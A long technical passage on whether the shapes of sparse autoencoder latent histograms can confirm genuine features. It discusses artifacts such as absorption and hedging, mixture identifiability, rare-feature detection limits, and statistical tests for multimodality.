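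Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data drawn from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. The obvious solution has two latents, one pointing at each centre, and an SAE with only two latents learns this solution for some values of λ. But they also built an SAE with 1,000 latents, using random draws from the data as the latent directions and tuning a few settings. They tried values of λ up to the point where the two-latent solution had almost stopped firing, and at every value the 1,000-latent SAE had a lower loss than the best two-latent solution. SAEs that they trained with many latents also used many of them.

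The histogram of the data along μ has two clear humps, at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A random draw from the data has a length of about 10, mostly from noise, so its cosine similarity with μ is only about 0.2. When the data are projected onto that draw's direction, the centres of the two clouds are 0.8 standard deviations apart. Two equal humps are separate only if their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, so the projections onto each of these latents form a single, nearly Gaussian hump.

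The histogram test works in this example, since it would accept the direction that separates the clouds and reject the 1,000 random ones. The example also shows that a sparse objective doesn't always favor bimodal projections. Directions with nearly Gaussian projections sometimes score better on it when a bias makes them fire rarely.

### Absorption

Absorption happens when one feature implies another. The token "short" starts with "s", so an SAE with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S" would have to use both on that token. It can use one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" latent and turning the "starts with S" latent off there.

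Chanin and colleagues ran a toy experiment with four features that had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 fired, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing on samples where both fired.

They also proved that this lowers the loss. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The general latent's encoder direction becomes w₀ − δw₁, and the specific latent's decoder column becomes w₁ + δw₀. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the general one occurs alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 penalty is

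p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. With the toy experiment's numbers, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder column grow longer than 1. If we hold it at length 1, the specific latent has to fire at √2 instead, but one latent at √2 is still cheaper than two at 1. Absorption doesn't need an L1 penalty either. It also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on similar data, because using fewer latents on one sample frees them for others.

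The histogram of the general latent barely changes. Its hump stays at 1 but now contains 20% of samples instead of 25%. The missing samples have joined the large spike at zero, where they are hard to notice. A Gemma Scope latent for "starts with S" has a similar gap that is easy to miss. Its F1 score is 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 being perfect), yet it does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

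If the feature's strength varies, absorption does change the latent's histogram. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary a little, its latent fired at 1.00 when feature 0 was alone and at 0.22 when both features were present at full strength. When feature 1 occurred with feature 0 only 95% of the time, the two values were 1.00 and 0.67. In both cases the latent's nonzero activations fall into two groups, so a test that rewards a second mode would give the latent a better score because of absorption.

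Comparing the general latent's activation with the projection onto its decoder column might reveal absorption that the histogram doesn't show. Absorption changes the latent's encoder but not its decoder column, which still points along the feature, so the projection should stay high on tokens like "short" even though the activation is zero. Tokens with a high projection and no activation would be worth checking for absorption, although interference and the normal threshold would produce some of them too.

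### Hedging and the wrong level of sparsity

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. With too few, an SAE may instead blend the features, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging. Their simplest experiment has two features and a single latent. Feature 1 is on for 25% of samples, and feature 2 is on for a fifth of those samples and no others. The latent learns a mixture in which feature 2 has about a quarter of feature 1's weight, when it should learn feature 1 alone.

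Minimizing reconstruction error leads the latent to mix some of feature 2 into feature 1. Whenever the latent fires, there is a 20% chance that feature 2 is present, so adding a little of it improves the reconstruction on average. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, since feature 2 never causes the latent to fire on additional samples. The latent learns a negative amount of feature 2 if the two features tend not to occur together, and learns feature 1 correctly if they are independent.

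Without noise, this blending would be visible because the latent would have one value when feature 1 is alone and another, 25% higher, when both features are present. But at a strength of 5 background standard deviations, these values are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart and would merge into one slightly wider hump. A separate bump would appear only if the features had strengths of more than 8 standard deviations.

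Hedging also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new latents, and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should move when a new latent takes over part of what it represented. They measured how far the old decoder columns moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. The result was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at 4,096 and below. Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, so no width avoids both problems.

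A wide SAE can still blend features if it has to use too few latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five artificial features, of which two were active on average. One of the five was positively correlated with each of the others. An SAE that could use two latents per sample learned all five features correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 latents per sample. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the correlated feature.

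A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. With only five latents allowed per sample, the trained SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, versus 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so minimising the error favoured abandoning the true features. Allowing 18 latents also caused blending, but many latents stayed correct, whereas allowing five damaged all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few latents per sample.

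Each latent in such an SAE contains small amounts of many correlated features. Their contributions add up like interference, so they should blur the histogram instead of adding distinct bumps. A tight limit on active latents also raises the effective threshold, which discards weak activations. The remaining nonzero activations might then look cleaner, with a more visible gap above zero, even though the latent's direction has become worse.

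### Missing, dead and nearly dead latents

Some features never get a latent, so a test of latents can't detect them. In one part of GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found that the activations contained the names of both the giver and the receiver, with the receiver's name represented slightly more strongly. Their SAEs had a latent for almost every receiver's name, but across a wide range of settings the researchers never found more than 22 latents for givers' names. When they weakened the representation of the receivers' names, more latents for givers' names appeared.

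Other latents exist but never fire. Simon and colleagues traced many of these to the average activation vector μ. A latent's pre-activation at the start of training can be written as

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

where w is its encoder direction. The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can bring the total above zero. If it is very positive, the latent fires on everything. With TopK, a latent also has to beat its competitors, and the ones that point along μ win every time.

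The severity depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the formula predicts that about 98% of latents will be dead at the start of training when γ is 15, which is roughly its value in the protein model AlphaFold3. The measured share was also 98%. Subtracting the mean beforehand reduced it to under 5%.

A dead latent's activations are all zero, so its firing rate is enough to identify it. Its pre-activations can have any shape, including two humps that both lie below zero. Such a latent could point along a genuine feature but have its cut-off in the wrong place. A test on pre-activations would then correctly pass the direction, even though the latent is useless with its current cut-off.

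Latents that hardly ever fire are a bigger problem for tests based on tails. If a latent fires on one token in a million, a sample of ten million tokens contains about ten nonzero values, too few to show the shape of their distribution. But the kurtosis of its activations, including the zeros, is around a million or more. Ranking latents by kurtosis would put these ultralow-density latents at the top, although almost none of them are interpretable.

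### Which artifacts a shape test would catch

None of the experiments described here was designed to test histogram shapes, so most of the predictions below are inferences. "Measured" refers to the SAE's behaviour.

| Artifact | Predicted shape | Basis | Would a shape test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 shrinkage | Same shape, closer to zero | Derived | No |
| Shrinkage from opposed features | Small extra bump at low values | Values from a worked example, shape inferred | No, and it may count the bump as a second mode |
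| Missing features | No latent to plot | Measured in GPT-2 Small | No |
| Ordinary splitting | Smaller hump in the same place | Splitting measured, shape inferred | No |
| Over-splitting of two Gaussian clouds | One nearly Gaussian hump in the projections | Loss measured, shape calculated | Yes |
| Full absorption | Hump unchanged, missing tokens hidden at zero | Activations measured in a toy model, shape inferred | No |
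| Partial absorption | Extra group of weaker activations | Activations measured in a toy model | No, and it may count the group as a second mode |
| Hedging | Slightly wider hump | Directions measured in a toy model, shape calculated | Rarely |
| Too few active latents | Blurred projections, but a cleaner gap above zero in the activations | Directions measured in a toy model, shape inferred | Only if the blur hides the second mode |
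| False positives from interference | Highest at the threshold, then falling; a false hump with TopK | Calculated | Yes with a fixed threshold, not with TopK |
| Dead latents | All zeros; pre-activations can have any shape | Deaths measured, shape inferred | Yes, but so does the firing rate |
| Nearly dead latents | A handful of values and enormous kurtosis | Calculated | No, and a kurtosis test would favour them |

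## What can be recovered from a mixture seen in one dimension

A histogram of projections mixes tokens that contain a feature with tokens that don't, with no labels to tell them apart. Even if we knew the exact distribution, with unlimited tokens and no distortion from the SAE, we might still be unable to recover the features behind it.

### When a mixture has only one explanation

A mixture of k components has the density

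g(z) = π₁f₁(z) + … + πₖfₖ(z)

where the weights π are positive and add up to 1. The mixture is identifiable if no other weights and components produce the same g. The definition in *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) ignores trivial differences, such as renumbering the components or splitting one component into two identical ones. Identifiability is about what an exactly known distribution determines, so it comes before any question of sample size. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that nobody can consistently estimate a parameter that isn't identifiable.

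Positive results all restrict the components. Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that finite mixtures from a family of distributions are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent, a condition that *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) restates. Linear independence means that no member of the family is a weighted sum of finitely many others, with negative weights allowed. If two different mixtures had the same density, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of components equal to zero, which linear independence rules out.

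Gaussians meet this condition. If a weighted sum of different Gaussians is zero everywhere, it is still zero after dividing by the widest one (or the rightmost of the widest, if several tie). Far to the right, every other term approaches zero, so the weight of the widest must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that the remaining weights are also zero. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) states the result for Gaussians and credits the general method to Teicher (1963).

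An on/off feature against a Gaussian background is therefore identifiable at any strength d and firing rate p, even if the histogram has only one mode. With a background of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the averages of z and z² are pd and 1 + pd², so

d = (E[z²] − 1)/E[z]  and  p = E[z]²/(E[z²] − 1)

A feature that fires with strength 4 on one token in a thousand doesn't add a second mode to the distribution. But the strength d = 4 and firing rate p = 0.001 can still be recovered from the moments E[z] = 0.004 and E[z²] = 1.016. Counting modes discards this information. But the recovery is very fragile. If the background's mean were 0.001 instead of 0, the same calculation would give a strength of 3.2 and a firing rate of 0.0016.

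Interference is only roughly Gaussian, so it would be better not to assume a Gaussian at all. Bordes, Mottelet and Vandekerkhove (2006), in *Semiparametric estimation of a two-component mixture model*, and Hunter, Wang and Hettmansperger (2007), in *Inference for mixtures of symmetric distributions*, independently studied two shifted copies of one density:

g(z) = λf(z − μ₁) + (1 − λ)f(z − μ₂)

Here f can be any density symmetric about zero. Both groups proved that g determines the weight, the two positions and f, unless the weights are equal or one of them is zero. Bordes and colleagues give a formula for the f implied by any guess at the weight and positions, and only the correct guess produces a symmetric f. Equal weights are excluded because they make the whole mixture symmetric too. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, a variable that takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 equally often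 could be a mixture of the pairs {0, 2} and {4, 6}, or of {0, 4} and {2, 6}.

Hunter and colleagues also show that assuming Gaussian components can give misleading estimates. They simulated a mixture of two heavy-tailed components, centred at −1 and 1, with 30% of the data in the first. Their own method estimated centres of −1.04 and 0.97 and a weight of 33% for the first component. Fitting two Gaussians instead put 0.6% of the data in a component centred at −5.48 and the rest in one centred at 0.33. With heavy-tailed projections, the same approach would make part of a tail look like a rare, strong feature.

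The symmetric model is also limited because it requires both components to have the same shape. On tokens with the feature, the projection is the background plus the feature's strength, so the shape stays the same only if the strength is constant, which isn't true of a graded feature. Bordes and colleagues note that the model is generally not identifiable if the components can have different widths.

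Another option is Bordes and Vandekerkhove's 2010 method, which treats the background as fully known and assumes only that the feature's component is symmetric. According to *Estimation of parametric and semiparametric mixture models using phi-divergences* (2016), it gives good estimates, even for components that are close together, if the weight is restricted to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. *Semiparametric two-component mixture models under L-moments constraints* (2016) reports that it does poorly when the unknown component is rare and can't handle a component with only nonnegative values. Both limitations apply to SAEs, because most features are rare and activations are never negative.

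### With unrestricted components, any density splits in endless ways

Without assumptions about the components, identifiability fails completely. Take any density g and any function a(z) with values between 0 and 1. Let π be the average of a(z) under g. Then

g(z) = π · [a(z)g(z)/π] + (1 − π) · [(1 − a(z))g(z)/(1 − π)]

and both expressions in square brackets are densities. Each choice of a gives a different split. For a standard Gaussian, a sharp step at zero gives a left half and a right half, while a gentle slope gives two lopsided, overlapping humps. So a perfectly Gaussian histogram could contain two groups of tokens, and a histogram with two humps could contain two groups that each include tokens from both humps.

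### Two concepts that look like one

Suppose a direction responds to Korean text on 0.05% of tokens and to HTTP requests on another 0.05%, always with a strength of 5 background standard deviations. The density of its projections is

0.999φ(z) + 0.0005φ(z − 5) + 0.0005φ(z − 5)

A direction that responds to a single concept on 0.1% of tokens has the density

0.999φ(z) + 0.001φ(z − 5)

These are the same function, so more data doesn't help distinguish the two directions. Any statistic calculated from the histogram has the same value for both, including the number of modes, the kurtosis, the tail mass and the parameters of a fitted mixture.

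The match is exact because the two concepts never occur on the same token. If they were independent, they would occur together on one token in four million, where the projection would be about 10. The excess kurtosis would then be 0.593 for the two concepts and 0.591 for the single one. Ten million tokens would include two or three with both concepts. With unlimited data we could see a tiny third hump near 10, but a single concept that was occasionally twice as strong would also produce it.

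The theorems about Gaussian mixtures don't rule this out, because identifiability is defined only up to trivial differences, which include splitting a component into identical parts. Allman and colleagues note that if two groups have the same distribution, their weights can vary freely as long as their sum stays fixed. So Korean text could account for half, 90%, or all of the hump.

If the strengths were 5 and 8, the histogram would have a separate hump for each concept, and the theorem for Gaussians would guarantee three components, including the background. But a single concept could produce the same two humps if its strength were 5 in some contexts and 8 in others. The number of components therefore need not equal the number of concepts, and the shape of a histogram cannot prove or disprove that a latent is monosemantic.

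A polysemantic latent may still match a genuine feature, since the network might represent "Korean text or HTTP requests" as a single feature. But the histogram can't show whether it does. Suppose the network instead has a separate feature for each concept, with perpendicular directions and strengths of 7.1. A direction halfway between them has an overlap of 0.71 with each, so it picks up a strength of 5 from either one. This direction matches neither feature, but it produces the same histogram as above, with a clear second mode.

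We need other information to tell the two cases apart. The simplest method is to read tokens from the hump, which would quickly reveal two subjects. We can also compare nearby directions. If we rotate the halfway direction by 45 degrees towards one of the two features, the hump moves out from 5 to 7.1 and loses half its tokens. If the direction had matched a single feature of strength 5, the same rotation would move the hump in to 3.5 and leave its size unchanged. But if the network uses one direction for both concepts, rotation doesn't help, and we would need to look at which other features are active on the same tokens.

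### Three independent views

Additional measurements can make a mixture identifiable without assuming anything about the shape of its components. Suppose each token belongs to one of two groups, and we take several on/off measurements that are independent within each group. Two measurements have four possible outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so they give us three numbers. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the weight of one group and the probability of "on" for each measurement in each group. With three measurements, we have seven numbers and seven unknowns.

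Measurements with continuous values follow the same pattern. Hall and Zhou proved in 2003 that three conditionally independent measurements are enough to recover two groups, provided every pair of measurements is dependent in the data as a whole. With only two measurements, they found a two-parameter family of solutions. Allman and colleagues extended the three-measurement result to any known number of groups, provided the groups' distributions are linearly independent in each measurement.

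*Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) covers the case where every view is an independent draw from the same component. Three draws are enough to identify a mixture of two different components. For three different components, five draws are enough, or three if the components are also linearly independent.

In the example with Korean text and HTTP requests, repeated readings of the latent don't meet the linear independence condition, because both concepts have the same distribution along it. These readings can't separate the concepts, however many we take. The views have to be measurements in which the concepts differ.

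The number of groups also has to be known, but here it is what we want to find out. Allman and colleagues prove that it equals the rank of the joint distribution of two views if the groups' distributions are linearly independent in both views. The rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the joint distribution as a sum of products, each a function of the first view times a function of the second. But any leftover dependence between the views can raise the rank and make one concept look like several.

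Layers, contexts and training seeds could each supply several views of the same concept, but none of them fits the conditions well.

Layers are probably the worst choice of views. In most language models each layer adds its output to the activation vector it received, and much of the interference at one layer therefore remains at the next. Views from different layers would be strongly dependent on each other, even among tokens that all contain the same concept.

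Neighbouring tokens may also help, since a passage of Korean text lasts for many tokens. Allman and colleagues analyse sequences as hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state can change at each step and each measurement depends only on the current state. With three states (Korean text, HTTP requests and neither) and an on/off measurement, five consecutive tokens determine the model for almost all parameter values. With three levels of measurement, three tokens are enough. But their proof doesn't cover two states that produce identical measurements, which is the difficult case here. In real text, topic and style also persist from token to token, so the interference does too.

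SAEs trained on one network with different random seeds all receive the same activation vectors, including the same interference. Separately trained networks would be better because each would pack its features differently, so a feature that raises the projection in one network might lower it in another. The interference would then be nearly uncorrelated across networks, although a token with many active features would still have more interference in every network. Using these networks together would also require matching their directions. If some of them represented the two concepts in separate directions, they would provide views in which the concepts can be distinguished.

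### Identifiable mixtures can still be hard to estimate

Identifiability concerns what could be recovered if g were known exactly, but in practice we have only a sample from it. When two components nearly coincide, separating them can require an enormous sample.

Chen published a well-known result in 1995 that the error in estimating a mixture's components shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, in the hardest cases. Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, found a mistake in the proof. The correct rate depends on how many components we allow, m, and how many the mixture is close to having, m₀:

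error ∝ n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2))

For a two-component mixture that is close to a single component, this rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with 16 times at Chen's rate and 4 times in ordinary problems.

Heinrich and Kahn illustrate the difficulty with two mixtures. One has equal weights at −2h and 2h, and the other has 80% of its weight at −h and 20% at 4h. Both have a mean of zero and an average square of 4h², so they first differ in the average cube. No test can reliably tell them apart when h is around n^(−1/6), where n is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, that is 0.1. For any fixed mixture, the error eventually falls at the ordinary n^(−1/2) rate, but reaching that rate takes more tokens the closer the components are.

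*Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments* (Wu and Yang, 2018) shows that the components are harder to estimate when the background width is unknown, because spreading the centres slightly apart looks almost the same as widening the background. The rate for two components is then n^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. When the width is known, the method can still estimate the overall density at the ordinary rate, so a histogram can be very accurate while the components behind it remain uncertain. With a known width, the ordinary rate also applies to the components if they are well separated and none is too rare.

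A rare feature raises a different problem, which is whether we can detect it at all. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, compare a pure Gaussian background with one in which a fraction p of the values is shifted up by d. They write p = n^(−β) and d = √(2r ln n). For large n, detection is possible if r is above this boundary and impossible if it is below:

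- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

If a feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and the sample has a million tokens, then β is 2/3, the boundary is at r = 1/6, and the smallest detectable strength is about 2.1. The feature needs a strength of about 4.3 before half of its tokens lie above the cut-off at which a token is more likely than not to contain it, and 5.2 to produce a second mode. So it could be detectable at less than half the strength that the second-mode test requires.

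Donoho and Jin's test, called higher criticism, counts the values above each of many thresholds, compares each count with what the background alone would give, and takes the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. It can be run without knowing p or d, and it works everywhere above the boundary. Near the boundary, the best evidence for a weak feature lies at about twice the feature's strength. Both kinds of token are rare that far out, but the number without the feature falls faster, so tokens with it make up a larger share of those that remain.

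The boundary is a large-sample result, and features must be stronger to be detected in real samples. With a strength of 3, about 10 tokens in the million would exceed 4.5, compared with 3 or 4 such tokens from the background alone. Donoho and Jin calculate one case above the boundary where, even with ten billion observations, the expected signal is smaller than the typical maximum from pure background.

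A bigger obstacle for SAEs is that the test relies on a few tokens in the far tail, so we have to know the background's tail very accurately. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes versions of the problem with other backgrounds, but we still have to specify the background. In the layer of ESM3 where random directions typically reached 8 standard deviations, a test that assumed a Gaussian background would report a feature in almost every direction. Even a correct detection would only show that some tokens differ from the background, not that they share one concept.

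### Using all the directions together

A single projection discards most of an activation vector. Methods that use the whole vector can sometimes determine the feature directions uniquely.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are sums of independent variables, each with its own direction. If at most one variable is Gaussian and there are no more variables than dimensions, the directions are unique up to order, sign and scale. ICA can't generally separate multiple Gaussian variables because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every side. Like the histogram test, ICA therefore relies on non-Gaussian shape, but it also requires the variables to be independent. The limit on the number of variables fits superposition poorly, because superposition involves more features than dimensions.

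Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness theorem that allows more features than dimensions and uses sparsity instead of independence. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M feature directions, with nonnegative strengths. They also need two conditions:

- Any combination of up to 2K features produces a vector whose length is at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of strengths. This keeps different combinations distinguishable.
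- Every set of K features occurs together, with strengths varied enough that the observed combinations don't fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same length requirement can reconstruct every vector exactly with fewer features per vector. A dictionary with the same M and K must be identical to the original except for the order of its features. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features on some inputs.

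They explain the idea with someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is shorter when both are present, but describing a tree alone now takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". The direction halfway between Korean text and HTTP requests has a similar drawback, which the histogram does not show. On a token with just one of the two concepts, this direction can account for at most half of the feature's squared length, so an exact reconstruction needs another direction as well.

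The second condition is hard to meet. Korean text and HTTP requests may never occur on the same token, which would violate it. Perfectly on/off features also violate it when K is at least 2, because each set of features then produces only one combination of strengths. These are also the features for which a second mode is clearest.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. It guarantees that such an SAE recovers the most common features if its loss is close enough to the best possible. The theorem requires each feature's strength to vary over an interval starting at zero, with no part of the interval much rarer than the rest. Many such features would fail the second-mode test, because their weak activations fill the gap between the humps. The theorem also requires that each feature sometimes occurs without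 each of the others, since nobody can separate two features that always occur together.

When one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", even the joint distribution leaves some freedom. Let feature i be the general one and feature j the specific one. For any λ of at least zero,

fᵢwᵢ + fⱼwⱼ = (fᵢ + λfⱼ)wᵢ + fⱼ(wⱼ − λwᵢ)

Both sides use two nonnegative activations, and each activation is nonzero on the same tokens on both sides. Peng and colleagues conclude that the directions aren't strictly unique, although the tokens on which each feature is active don't change. But the histogram of the general feature's activations does change with λ. If both strengths are 5 and λ is 0.5, the general feature's activation is 5 when it occurs alone and 7.5 when the specific feature is also present. If λ is 0, it is 5 in both cases. A test on activations could therefore find one hump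 or two in equally sparse descriptions of the same data.

### Shape in two dimensions

Some features may need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) developed two shape statistics to find them in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift turns it into either two statistically independent parts or a mixture of two kinds of points that don't overlap, one of which lies in fewer dimensions.

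The separability index tests for independent parts:

S = the smallest mutual information between the two parts, over all rotations

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one variable from another, and it is zero if they are independent. A low S therefore means that the feature splits into independent parts. For two-dimensional data, Engels and colleagues estimate the mutual information at many rotation angles.

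The mixture index tests for the other kind of split:

M = the largest possible share of points with |v·f + c| < ε√(E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is the feature's value, and the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. The maximum occurs at the narrow band that contains the most points. The band's width depends on how spread out the points are along v. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and find the band by gradient descent.

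If two features are equally common and never occur together, their points lie on two separate axes. Without noise, a band along one axis contains at least half the points, so the mixture index M is at least 0.5. Points spread evenly around a circle score only about 0.22, with the best band at the circle's edge. The index could therefore help detect that the direction halfway between Korean text and HTTP requests is a blend. In the plane of those two features, the active tokens would lie near two axes, and a high M would show that the plane contains two features. But someone has to find the plane first, and a single blended latent doesn't provide it.

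Engels and colleagues looked for planes by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. In GPT-2 they formed 1,000 clusters and rebuilt the activations from each cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of them fired. They calculated both indices on up to four planes per cluster, defined by neighbouring pairs of principal components, and averaged the results. They ranked the clusters by (1 − M) × S, which is high for features that don't split in either way.

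Engels and colleagues had already found three clusters by eye, in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century form circles. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but a different way of combining the indices ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' position depends heavily on the formula. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable clusters near the top. They suggest that they may have failed to interpret some, their clustering may have missed others, many features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many to find.

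## Statistical tests for more than one mode

A histogram of a finite sample nearly always has bumps, and narrower bins produce more of them. Researchers can use several statistical tests to check whether a second bump reflects the underlying distribution or arose by chance. The null hypothesis of these tests is that the distribution is unimodal (has only one mode), whatever its shape. The tests suit projections because interference is only roughly Gaussian.

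### The dip test

The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If a distribution is unimodal, this curve gets steeper up to the mode and flatter after it. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far the sample's own cumulative curve, Fₙ, is from the nearest curve G with this property:

D = min over unimodal G of [max over x of |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|]

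D is called the dip. It can't exceed 1/4, a value it approaches when the sample consists of two tight, equal clumps.

To estimate a p-value, the test draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and calculates the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. Because the uniform distribution is flat, random bumps in a sample easily look like modes. Hartigan and Hartigan describe it as the least favourable unimodal distribution for large samples, though MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012) calls this a very plausible conjecture.

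Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* gives an example in which n = 63 values have a dip of D = 0.0595 and a p-value of 0.087. In this example √n × D is 0.47, so the cut-off for a p-value of 0.05 is a little higher, at about D = 0.5/√n. The standard table of simulated dips stops at 72,000 values, but this cut-off also applies to larger samples because √n × D has nearly the same distribution for all large n.

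### Silverman's bandwidth test

Silverman's 1981 test smooths the data by replacing each point with a Gaussian bump of width h, called the bandwidth, and averaging the bumps. A large enough h gives a curve with one mode, and decreasing h never reduces the number of modes. The test statistic is the critical bandwidth, the smallest h at which the curve still has only one mode. Two well-separated humps take a lot of smoothing to merge, so they give a large critical bandwidth.

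To calibrate the test, Silverman draws new samples from the smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth, rescaled to keep the original variance. This curve is unimodal but otherwise resembles the data. The test rejects unimodality at the 5% level if the observed critical bandwidth is larger than at least 95% of the critical bandwidths of the new samples.

Hall and York proved in 2001 that this calibration is wrong even for very large samples. They also noted that a few extreme values can determine the critical bandwidth, since an isolated point forms its own bump until h is large enough to merge it with the rest. Their version of the test counts modes only within a chosen interval and multiplies the observed critical bandwidth by a correction factor. This factor is about 1.13 at the 5% level, according to the formula in *multimode* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2018), a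 paper on an R package for these tests.

The choice of interval matters a lot for SAE latents because a rare feature's hump lies among the extreme values. An interval that excludes the tail would also exclude the hump, while a wide interval would let a few outliers dominate the result.

### The excess-mass test

Müller and Sawitzki's 1991 test looks for places where probability is concentrated. Choose a height λ and find the interval that maximises

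(share of the sample in the interval) − λ × (length of the interval)

This maximum is the excess mass for one mode. The excess mass for two modes is the largest total score of two separate intervals. The test statistic is the largest improvement from allowing a second interval, over all values of λ.

This improvement is exactly twice the dip. Müller and Sawitzki also calibrated their test on uniform samples, so it is the same as Hartigan and Hartigan's when testing one mode against more than one. The excess-mass version can also test other hypotheses, such as two modes against three.

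Later work changed how the test is calibrated. Cheng and Hall showed in 1998 that for large unimodal samples, the distribution of the statistic depends only on how sharp the peak is, so they simulated from a normal, beta or Student t distribution with a peak of matching sharpness. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) instead simulates from the data's smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth, after adjusting its curvature at the peaks and valleys.

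They compared the tests on ten unimodal distributions, with 500 samples of each size. With 1,000 values per sample and a 10% significance level, the dip test rejected unimodality at most about 0.2% of the time. Because it rejects so rarely, it also misses real modes. Cheng and Hall's calibration was accurate for simple distributions but not for some skewed ones. The new calibration's error rate was close to the intended rate for most distributions, and so was that of Hall and York's in large samples, given the right interval.

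No test was clearly the best at finding real second modes. In one distribution, Hall and York's test was the only well-calibrated test to detect a small second mode. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar case, a lopsided projection for which the dip test gave a p-value of 0.234 and Silverman's test gave one below 0.002. This weakness of the dip test matters here because rare features produce very lopsided mixtures.

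### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient is much easier to calculate:

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient, b, uses ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Researchers usually treat values of b above 5/9 (about 0.556) as a sign of bimodality, because having two modes tends to make a distribution skewed, light-tailed or both. But b doesn't detect a second peak directly, and a skewed distribution with one mode can also score highly.

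Gamma distributions show the problem. With shape parameter a, the squared skewness is 4/a and the kurtosis is 3 + 6/a, so

b = (a + 4) / (3a + 6)

When a is 1, the distribution is exponential and b is exactly 5/9. The uniform distribution has the same b, because its skewness is 0 and its kurtosis is 1.8. When a is 0.5, b is 0.6, even though the density falls steadily from a single peak at zero.

| Distribution | Modes | b |
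|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 1 (flat) | 0.56 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.56 |
| Gamma, shape 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| On/off feature, p = 0.5, strength 5 | 2 | 0.66 |
| On/off feature, p = 0.001, strength 5 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian noise after a ReLU, firing rate 0.13% | 1 | 0.79 |

The last two rows show that this coefficient doesn't work for SAEs. The rare on/off feature has two modes but scores lower than a Gaussian. Pure noise easily passes the test once a ReLU has set most of it to zero.

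### Comparing one Gaussian with two

Another common approach fits one Gaussian to the data, then two, and compares the fits. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the data are under the second model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also charges for extra parameters:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the sample size, and L is the likelihood of the fitted model. The model with the lower BIC wins.

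The null hypothesis is now a single Gaussian, which is much narrower than unimodality. By the two-mode thresholds, an on/off feature with strength 4 and a firing rate of 0.001 has one mode. But with a million tokens, adding a second Gaussian of the same width would increase 2 ln L by about 3,500, while the BIC penalty for its two extra parameters would be only 28. Selecting by BIC would therefore correctly give two components.

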